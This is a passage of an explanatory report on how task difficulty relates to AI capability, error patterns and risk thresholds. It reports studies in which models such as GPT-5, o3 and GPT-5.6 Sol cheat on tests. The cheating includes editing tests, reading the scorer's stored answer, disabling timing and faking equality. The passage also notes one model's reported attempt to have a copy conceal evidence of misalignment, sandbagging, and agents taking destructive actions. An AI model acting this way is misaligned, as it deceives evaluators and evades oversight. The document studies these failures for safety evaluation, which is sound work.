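Both models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test examples from its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the hidden test would contain. So how easy a task is to check depends partly on which system is doing it. A system that can design good tests can give itself some of the feedback that a task lacks, which is another reason evaluation design is an important ability.

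METR measures a task's difficulty by averaging the times of people who succeeded at it, which requires a way to tell who succeeded. Someone can write a plan for aligning a superhuman system in an afternoon, but nobody can tell whether they completed a four-hour task or failed a much longer one. Timed benchmarks will therefore tend to leave out research whose success is this hard to judge, and a long time horizon is very little evidence of whether a system can do it.

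This also affects the hope that useful alignment research will come before dangerous abilities. Breaking into a computer usually gives clear feedback, and so does reducing a known alignment failure. AI systems are already good at both. Conceptual alignment research gives much poorer feedback, so AI systems may become able to do it later than some dangerous tasks, even if it would take a person less time. However, a takeover would probably also require strategy, stealth and an understanding of opponents, and METR found that agents were weak at all three. A takeover is also hard to practise, since a failed attempt would alert people. So poor feedback may delay the most dangerous abilities as well as the most useful research, and nobody has shown which it delays more.

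## Do AI systems behave worse as tasks get harder?

AI systems fail more often at harder tasks, and on long tasks their failures tend to vary from one attempt to the next. There is much less evidence that difficulty makes them more inclined to misbehave. When researchers gave models a chance to cheat on every task in a set, the models cheated more on the easier ones.

If good behaviour tends to break down on very hard tasks, a system that behaves well on today's tasks could still behave badly on the ones that matter most for alignment. The strawberry task is one example, since it asks a system to do something extremely hard and then do nothing else.

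### Wrong answers instead of no answer

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues published an early study in Nature of how language models' errors change with task difficulty. They compared older and newer models from three families (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) on questions ranging from very easy to very hard. The older models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. Larger models with more training in following instructions got more questions right, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to questions the older models had avoided. They made mistakes even on easy questions, so users couldn't fully trust them at any level of difficulty.

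A wrong answer isn't dishonest if the model can't tell that it is wrong, so this was partly a failure of ability. But the models also tended to answer anyway, and training had apparently strengthened that tendency. The models in that study are now very old, but mistakes on easy tasks haven't disappeared. Claude Opus 4.6 still failed some of METR's tasks that take people less than 15 minutes.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

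A system can fail because it reliably aims at the wrong thing or because it blunders. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving models the same task many times. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. The researchers then calculated the share of the error that comes from scatter, which they call error-incoherence:

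error-incoherence = variance / error

A value of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a value near 1 means its failures follow almost no pattern.

Suppose a programming task has ten automatic tests, and a model passes each one in 60% of its runs. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average score on each test is 0.6, which is 0.4 below perfect, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the total error is 0.40 and the error-incoherence is 60%. Another model passes the same six tests in every run and always fails the other four. Its total error is also 0.40, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is zero.

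Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, usually at least 30 times per question. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about attitudes that might make an AI system risky. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probability a model gives each answer.

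In every setting, the errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder. To separate length from difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

This controls for the question's difficulty, but perhaps not for its other properties. On some questions, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the answers, while a long argument could lead to any of them. Answers would then vary more when the reasoning was longer, regardless of the model.

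The effect of model size was mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error that was inconsistent stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

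Averaging several answers to the same question makes errors more consistent because it reduces the variance but not the bias. If bias and variance each make up half of the error, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to a tenth, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, falls from 50% to about 9%. Averaging works for exam questions, but much less well for agents whose actions are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

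### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues take their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal that nobody trained into it. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

If they are right, some of the worst scenarios become less likely. Seizing power would presumably take a long series of steps towards one goal, and a system that fails differently each time would be bad at that. Accidents would still be dangerous and could be hard to catch in testing. A system that does something disastrous in one run in a hundred has a 94% chance of getting through six test runs without doing it.

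Critics have raised several objections to this reading. One is that error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more reliable. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.2 to 0.001 and its variance falls from 0.2 to 0.01, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 91%, even though both kinds of error are much smaller. Such a model could be very good at carrying out a long plan. AI companies are working hard to build systems like this, and time horizons have been growing quickly.

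Bias can also come from a lack of ability. A model that fails the same four tests in every run may be unable to pass them, which is different from pursuing a wrong goal. Repeated runs on a METR task usually have the same outcome, so many of a system's failures there would count as bias. The split between bias and variance therefore doesn't separate problems of capability from problems of propensity well.

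The most serious objection is that an experiment like this one could miss deception. A system that behaves well whenever it might be under test, and pursues its own goal otherwise, would show very little bias. Defenders of the paper reply that scheming would show up as consistent error. That is true if the test includes a situation where the system would act on its scheme, but exam questions and software bugs give it little reason to.

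The finding about length seems fairly solid for the models Hägele and colleagues tested, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. It is weak evidence about much more capable systems with goals of their own. The researchers acknowledge that they can measure bias only where there is a well-defined right answer, which leaves out hidden and open-ended goals.

They also point to an exception that may matter more than the general finding. They believe that the score in their tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that when a score doesn't match, a more capable model would get better at pursuing the wrong target, and its errors would be consistent.

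### Tests that nobody can pass honestly

Software tests are a good place to look for cheating, because a programmer wants working code but the score counts only passed tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and alters the tests to contradict the instructions. In one puzzle, a function has to count certain whole numbers, and the right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A solution that follows the instructions fails the altered tests, so any pass means that the model has cheated.

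Zhong and colleagues told the models to follow the written instructions, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. The models often cheated anyway. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which a single expected result was wrong. In another version, the researchers kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. The rates for three of the models on that version were:

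| Model | Cheating rate | With an option to hand the task to a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Much smaller drop than for the other two |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that would count as equal to any text, so that two contradictory tests would both pass.

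More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers can apparently make a model more capable and better behaved at the same time, at least on this kind of task.

The wording of the instructions sometimes affected the cheating rate far more than the choice of model did. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one loose set of instructions and 1% under the strictest, although the puzzles were equally hard in both cases. The strictest instructions lowered o3's rate on the same puzzles from more than 85% to 33%. On SWE-bench, looser wording made less difference, raising GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

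Zhong and colleagues also compared tasks of different difficulty. On SWE-bench, the easier the original task was, the more often the models cheated on its impossible version. They suggest that this is because cheating also takes work. In a complicated project, a model may have to understand several files before it can find a way to get around the tests.

This result is an average over tasks and models. An important limitation is that every task in the benchmark was impossible, so honest work could not succeed at any difficulty level. In ordinary work, a model can solve most easy tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on them.

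Cheating was harder to detect on the more complex tasks. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to look for cheating in records of the runs, the models caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a wrong test by saying that it was preserving compatibility with older software. It isn't clear whether the model was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

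### Cheating on METR's tasks

Models have also cheated on METR's tasks, which are possible to solve. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's collections of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, or in at least about 30% of runs. METR found cheating in every run of one RE-Bench task.

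RE-Bench is harder, but METR lists difficulty as only one possible reason for the gap. The agent software also differed, and on RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of doing so. METR couldn't tell how much each factor contributed.

Misunderstanding what the user wanted doesn't explain all of the cheating. When METR asked o3 to write a very fast program, the model instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated, and it disabled part of the timing. METR then asked ten times whether this plan was what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time. On another task, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences.

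People who try METR's tasks face the same difficulty and are paid more for better scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People do have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally caught them doing it. Still, the contrast suggests that difficulty and a reward for success aren't enough to produce this much cheating.

A small follow-up project on BlueDot's blog kept the same RE-Bench task and changed only the prompt. o3 cheated in ten out of ten runs, and clearer instructions didn't help. When the prompt threatened disqualification for cheating, o3 cheated in three out of ten. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only ten runs per prompt. But METR had found that asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on a similar task, so the effect may depend on the exact wording.

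By 2026, cheating had become common enough to upset the measurement of capability. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
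| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

When METR excluded the runs with cheating, it had no data left for several long tasks, which means that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated in every run on them. This fits with models cheating more on harder tasks, but also with long tasks offering more ways to cheat, since they have more files and give the model more time to explore them.

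Either way, these failures were consistent. A model that cheats in every run has an error-incoherence of zero. Hägele and colleagues feared this would happen where the score diverges from the intended goal. Their results and METR's are compatible, because a model may make unpredictable mistakes when a long task offers no shortcut and cheat reliably when it does.

### Opportunity and inclination

Difficulty can increase cheating without making a system any more inclined to cheat. A rough formula shows how:

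P(cheating) = P(honest work fails) × P(the system finds a shortcut) × P(it takes the shortcut)

A system can cheat more often on hard tasks without being more inclined to cheat. Suppose that honest work fails on 10% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and that when it fails, the system finds a shortcut half the time and takes 40% of the shortcuts it finds. It will cheat on 2% of the easy tasks and 16% of the hard ones. Only the 40% reflects the system's propensity to cheat, and it is the same for both kinds of task, so the higher rate on hard tasks doesn't show that the system's character gets worse under pressure. If shortcuts are harder to find in complicated tasks, and the system finds one only a quarter of the time, the rate on hard tasks falls to 8%.

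The formula is too simple, since a system may take a shortcut without trying honest work first, but it helps sort the evidence. In ImpossibleBench, honest work always fails, so the results depend only on the other two factors, which together fell as tasks got harder. A little evidence also suggests that failure leads to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models resubmit their work after hearing which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on SWE-bench rose from 33% to 38%. The changes in wording, which affected the last factor most, had a much larger effect on the cheating rate.

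The evidence is far from conclusive, but it favours the view that difficulty predicts the opportunity and pressure to misbehave rather than the inclination. A better experiment would plant the same easy shortcut in solvable tasks of many difficulty levels, which neither ImpossibleBench nor METR's comparison does. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of cheating, has part of this design. It gives agents programming problems with test files they can read and edit, and it hides some test cases to help show whether a solution works. Researchers could sort such problems by difficulty and compare how often agents cheat at each level.

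They would also need to look at other kinds of misconduct, because cheating on software tests may not be typical. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks covering harmful requests, malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and goals that conflict with ethical or legal limits. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the four safety rankings scored 0.10, which is no better than chance. A model that looks well behaved on one benchmark may therefore look bad on another, and a relationship between difficulty and cheating might not hold for other misconduct, such as complying with harmful requests.

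METR also points out that a model with a low rate of visible misconduct may be behaving well or may be hiding what it does. GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassured METR in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misconduct, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. If cheating is also harder to spot in complex work, as it was in ImpossibleBench, a falling rate of detected cheating on hard tasks is particularly difficult to interpret.

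Longer tasks can also make behaviour worse simply because the agent loses some of its instructions. An agent can keep only a limited amount of text in view, so on a long task its software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. Li and colleagues warn that the summary may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. Such an agent may be no more reckless than it was at the start, and a short test would not reveal the problem.

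## At what level of difficulty does a capability signal danger?

No single level of difficulty separates harmless AI systems from dangerous ones. A low score can support the argument that a system is too weak to cause a particular harm, even if it would behave badly given the chance. A high score rules out that argument but doesn't show that harm is likely. In November 2025, METR judged that systems with a 50% time horizon below 20 hours were too weak to pose the threats that worried it most. The strongest systems have since passed 20 hours, and METR and Anthropic now pay more attention to whether AI is already speeding up AI research.

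### The inability argument

An inability argument goes like this:

1. Causing the harm requires success at a task of difficulty D.
2. The system fails at tasks well below D.
3. Therefore, the system cannot cause the harm.

Both premises are harder to establish than they look.

A harmful task may split into easier steps. Suppose a theft would take an expert 40 hours, and a system can reliably do only tasks of up to four hours. If a person can divide the theft into ten four-hour jobs and pass the results along, the system's limit no longer prevents the theft. So D has to be the difficulty of the hardest step in the easiest plan, allowing for any help the system could get from people or other software. Evaluators can estimate this only for the plans they have thought of.

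The test also has to come from the right field, since a system that can't complete an hour-long debugging task may still be good at defrauding people. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. This is less surprising given that the study deliberately excluded programming tests and didn't include METR's tasks. Still, a low score on those six benchmarks would be only indirect evidence that a system couldn't escape human control.

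The system's failures must also come from a lack of ability, and weak elicitation can hide much of what a system can do. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes with METR's agent software, but less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software. The two sets of tasks weren't quite the same, but an evaluator who had used only the Codex software would probably have greatly underestimated the model. A system may also recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

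### Many tries and many steps

How often a system has to fail before it counts as unable depends on the harm. If it has a 5% chance of success per try and makes 100 independent tries, its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

By contrast, a system that succeeds at 80% of individual steps will complete ten independent steps in a row only 11% of the time (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). In these examples, the system with the 5% success rate is about nine times as likely to cause the harm, even though it would look far worse on a benchmark. A system's 50% horizon is therefore not enough to determine how dangerous it is.

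Real attempts are seldom independent, since repeated runs on the same task tend to end the same way. A failed attempt may also alert somebody. If each failure has a 10% chance of getting the system shut down, a system with a 5% success rate has only about a 34% chance of succeeding before it is shut down, even with unlimited attempts. If each failure has a 50% chance of causing a shutdown, the system's chance of success falls below 10%.

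People might want the total risk of a catastrophe to stay below one in a thousand, even over a hundred tries. Each try could then have at most about a 0.001% chance of success. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of four hours. On METR's curve, with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier examples, its success rate falls that low only on tasks that would take a person about 1,200 working years. On Toby Ord's model, which assumes a constant chance of failure, it falls that low on tasks that would take a person 66 hours. Nobody has tested either curve at such low success rates, so a horizon can't show that the risk is this small.

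### High ability without high risk

A system isn't necessarily dangerous when an inability argument fails, because harm also depends on the system's propensities, its users, what it has access to and how good the defences are.

Suppose a system succeeds at some harmful task 90% of the time, attempts it in one run out of 10,000, and gets past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.0001 × 0.1, or nine in a million per run, which means about ninety incidents over ten million runs. Halving the success rate would halve the risk, while different training or different users could easily change the number of attempts, and so the risk, by a factor of a hundred. This calculation understates the risk from very capable systems, since they are presumably also better at getting past safeguards.

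Some very hard tasks are harmless. METR's examples of tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours include writing a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. But an agent with the right permissions may be able to delete a company's backups with a single short command. An agent's lack of skill can also be a hazard. METR noted that agents which could solve many hour-long programming tasks also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

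Burden and Hernández-Orallo therefore treat capability as only one of three factors in risk. They read capability and generality off an agent's curve of success against difficulty, and add a third factor, control, which is how deliberate and predictable the agent's behaviour is. (People's control over the agent is a different matter.) In their example of an agent moving around a grid, the formula is

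control = H_max − H

Here H is the entropy, in bits, of the squares the agent visits. It measures how widely the visits are spread, and H_max is its largest possible value. On a grid of 16 squares, an agent that visits every square equally often has an entropy of 4 bits and a control of zero. An agent that divides its time equally among four squares has an entropy of 2 bits and a control of 2.

The risk is the probability that the agent falls into a pit, a square it can never leave. Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with capability and generality and to fall with control, but they mention exceptions. Very incompetent systems are dangerous because they fail at their duties, though people can anticipate such failures. More capable systems find solutions that nobody foresaw. A more general system takes longer to check because it can do more kinds of things, but people can rely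 on it not to fail at easy tasks.

Separating the three factors is useful, but the grid leaves out the case that matters most for alignment, in which an agent does harm by succeeding. An agent in one of the grid's pits can't reach its goal, so an agent that reliably succeeds there is almost automatically safe. A system that seizes California's farmland to grow more strawberries could cause a disaster while acting with great control. Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that deliberate action is reassuring only when the agent's goals fit people's standards of safety.

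Risk also depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and test scores usually measure neither. Yu and colleagues show this for likelihood with Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful requests. Because hateful requests were also nearly three times as common in real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimate that the model would give about seven harmful answers to them per 100,000 queries, compared with one to requests about self-harm. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 gave a principled reason for their levels.

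*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a scale of severity that compares how well things go with a system to how well they would go if nobody deployed it. The bottom of the scale, 0, is a world whose course has nothing to do with human preferences, which is roughly a world without the benefits of everything people have done. If a world without the system is worth 100, a robot that knocks over a vase might lower the value to 99.9999. A system that lowers it to 40 has undone 60% of those benefits.

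This definition doesn't depend on how hard it was for the system to do the damage. It also uses expected values, so a guaranteed loss of 1 point and a 1% chance of losing all 100 count as equally bad. Someone who cares especially about the worst outcomes would need to look at likelihood and severity separately.

### METR's 20-hour limit

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025, is a rare example of a complete inability argument with numbers. METR considered two threats that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise sets off a very rapid growth in AI abilities. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI system gets and keeps the resources to run independently of people and avoids being shut down. The argument had four steps:

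1. METR measured the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes.
2. It estimated how fast the horizons of OpenAI's models had been growing, and assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days before the release.
3. It projected this growth to April 2026 and took a value that only 2.5% of its simulations exceeded, which was 13 hours and 25 minutes.
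4. It judged that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too short for either threat.

The last step relied on judgement about real work. METR reasoned that checking and correcting an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time an engineer would need to write it, at least in some areas. Engineers who still had to do this could not become ten times as fast, even if the AI wrote the code instantly. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require nearly full automation of engineering, which seemed unlikely for agents that still failed many day-long tasks. Rogue replication would require reliable work against opponents such as the police and fraud investigators. These are sensible reasons to think 20 hours was too short, but they don't show what length would be enough.

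In its earlier report on GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, METR instead judged further development unlikely to be dangerous as long as the improvement was no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later recognised that this limit was somewhat circular, because it predicted that models would be safe if they didn't improve too much. Setting the limit for six months was better because it committed METR to a forecast that could turn out wrong.

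The argument had a wide margin in 2025. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose to 3 hours and 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to about 5 hours and 15 minutes when it also counted successful cheating as success. The top of the second estimate's confidence interval was still only 17.4 hours. However, METR relied on several assurances from OpenAI that it had not verified, including that OpenAI had shared any tools known to improve the model's performance drastically. METR also assumed that no sudden breakthrough would occur.

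METR's test could not have measured a 20-hour horizon. To find the test's ceiling, METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. This agent's horizon was only about 10 hours, or 15 hours and 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. The ceiling didn't matter while models failed at much shorter tasks, but because of it the test could show only that a system was safely below the limit, not that it had crossed it.

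The margin disappeared within about a year. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the worst case it had projected for OpenAI's models, and the strongest systems now have horizons of about a working week. These figures are only roughly comparable because METR has changed its tasks. Judging by how the move to Time Horizon 1.1 affected the estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the old 20 hours might correspond to between 22 and 31 hours on that set. A working week is longer than that, but that estimate comes from yet another set of tasks.

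Passing the 20-hour limit means only that this particular argument no longer works, because METR never claimed that a system would be dangerous above it. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. An argument based on these weaknesses is much less secure than one based on failure at tasks far easier than causing the harm.

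### What developers and the EU use as thresholds

Unlike METR's limit, most thresholds that developers and regulators use don't refer to task length. The commentary *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* explains that OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for separate fields. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology and released it with the corresponding safeguards, but judged that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement.

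The commentary also considers these tests unusually trustworthy, since a developer has little reason to inflate a score that would require more safeguards. But the same incentive could lead a developer to put little effort into elicitation, so a low score needs more scrutiny than a high one.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google also considered whether AI was speeding up the company's research, which is close to the question Anthropic now asks.

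According to Prandi and colleagues, the EU's AI Act identifies models that may pose "systemic risks" mainly by a different proxy, the amount of computing used to build them. The Code of Practice then asks developers to look at a model's capabilities, its propensities, and its "affordances", meaning what its users and surroundings allow it to do. The capabilities include hacking, long-term planning and automated AI research, and the propensities include lawlessness and seeking power. The list doesn't give a difficulty level for any of them, but by including propensities and affordances, it covers parts of risk that no difficulty score can measure.

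Anthropic's threshold for AI research is based on the speed of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. A system could cross this threshold without being able to do any particular hard task by itself.

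### Has AI doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company considered a factor above two plausible, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

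METR then made its own assessment and concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

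The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
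| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3 to 3 times |

METR had two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other developers may tune their models more to benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably also contributed in late 2025.

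If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress 1.8 times as fast. At the same share, a total speedup of 1.3 times would mean 1.24 times from AI alone, and a total of 3 times would mean 2.6. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold therefore depends partly on how strictly one reads "due to AI". Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In its stock market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

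A model could cross the threshold while the risk of catastrophe is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early warning is useful only if it comes before serious danger.

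### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the speed of progress probably requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates the necessary speed-up like this:

1. AI capabilities improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
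2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power doesn't grow faster, the work has to increase by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. The speed-up needed today might therefore be about ten times.

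Cotra considers the result very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up. In 2025, METR defined a dangerous speed-up of AI researchers as tenfold. If Cotra is right, Anthropic has reached roughly that level only a year after METR thought it unlikely within six months.

The true figure may be lower. METR expected a tenfold speed-up to require nearly full automation of engineering. According to Bot Mutiny, its November assessment found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model entirely by itself. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. If half the doubling came from something other than AI, the speed-up in Cotra's calculation would be far smaller.

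Direct evidence on researchers' speed is poor. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculated that the increase in merged code still implies coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, although others at METR disagree. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that respondents typically believed AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

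People can also be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, though they thought it was making them faster. The tools are now much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is a good reason not to rely heavily on the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's staff.

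### From difficult tasks to observed effects

METR and Anthropic turned to observed effects partly because they were running out of difficult tasks. METR couldn't have told whether GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below 20 hours, because its estimate depended so heavily on how it treated cheating. By September, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it used its own tests only to supplement information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview.

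Another reason is that AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do the whole job. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. Suppose AI can do 80% of the work almost instantly but cannot do the remaining 20% at all. It would fail a test of completing entire projects alone, yet people working with it could be up to five times as fast. An inability argument about full automation would not account for this speed-up.

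METR had also decided to assess whole companies, and its November 2025 progress report (METR, 2025) describes plans to use evidence of real-world impacts alongside tests of individual models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now covers how much AI automation is speeding up capability growth inside a company, whether training may be hiding evidence of misalignment, and whether internal agents could get away with serious harm. The last two are about propensity and defences, which METR's time horizons were not meant to measure.

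Measuring an effect avoids guessing how a benchmark score translates into real work. It also includes models the company has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue there had been one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no acceleration. That explanation no longer fits when the internal models are included.

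Outsiders, however, have to trust the people who saw the data. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Outsiders can't check the reasons for METR's 80% the way they can read a published benchmark task and dispute its difficulty. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Even so, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) calls the findings significant because most information about AI and its risks has come from the companies themselves.

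The measurement still depends on task difficulty, because Anthropic's index, like Epoch AI's, relies on estimates of how difficult benchmarks are. METR's 2025 limit required only knowing whether a system was above or below a threshold, whereas an acceleration of 1.9 depends on the distances between points on the scale, which are less reliable than their order. If ten points at the top of the scale represent a smaller improvement than ten points lower down, the true acceleration is less than 1.9, and if they represent a larger one, it is more. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes it harder to tell which is the case.

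A threshold for the speed of AI research also does not directly measure other dangers. A model could become able to carry out a serious cyberattack while research continued at the same pace, so hacking still needs its own tests. The speed of progress does not show how capable the systems are either, since a company with weak models could double its pace too.

Finally, an effect can be measured only after it has begun. METR's November review covered models from July, and Anthropic's public report in August had said that the twofold speedup was still to come. If progress was twice as fast, those nearly four months brought as much improvement as almost eight months had before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A difficulty test can in principle give a warning before anyone uses a model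 for research, but only if its tasks are hard enough for the model to fail.
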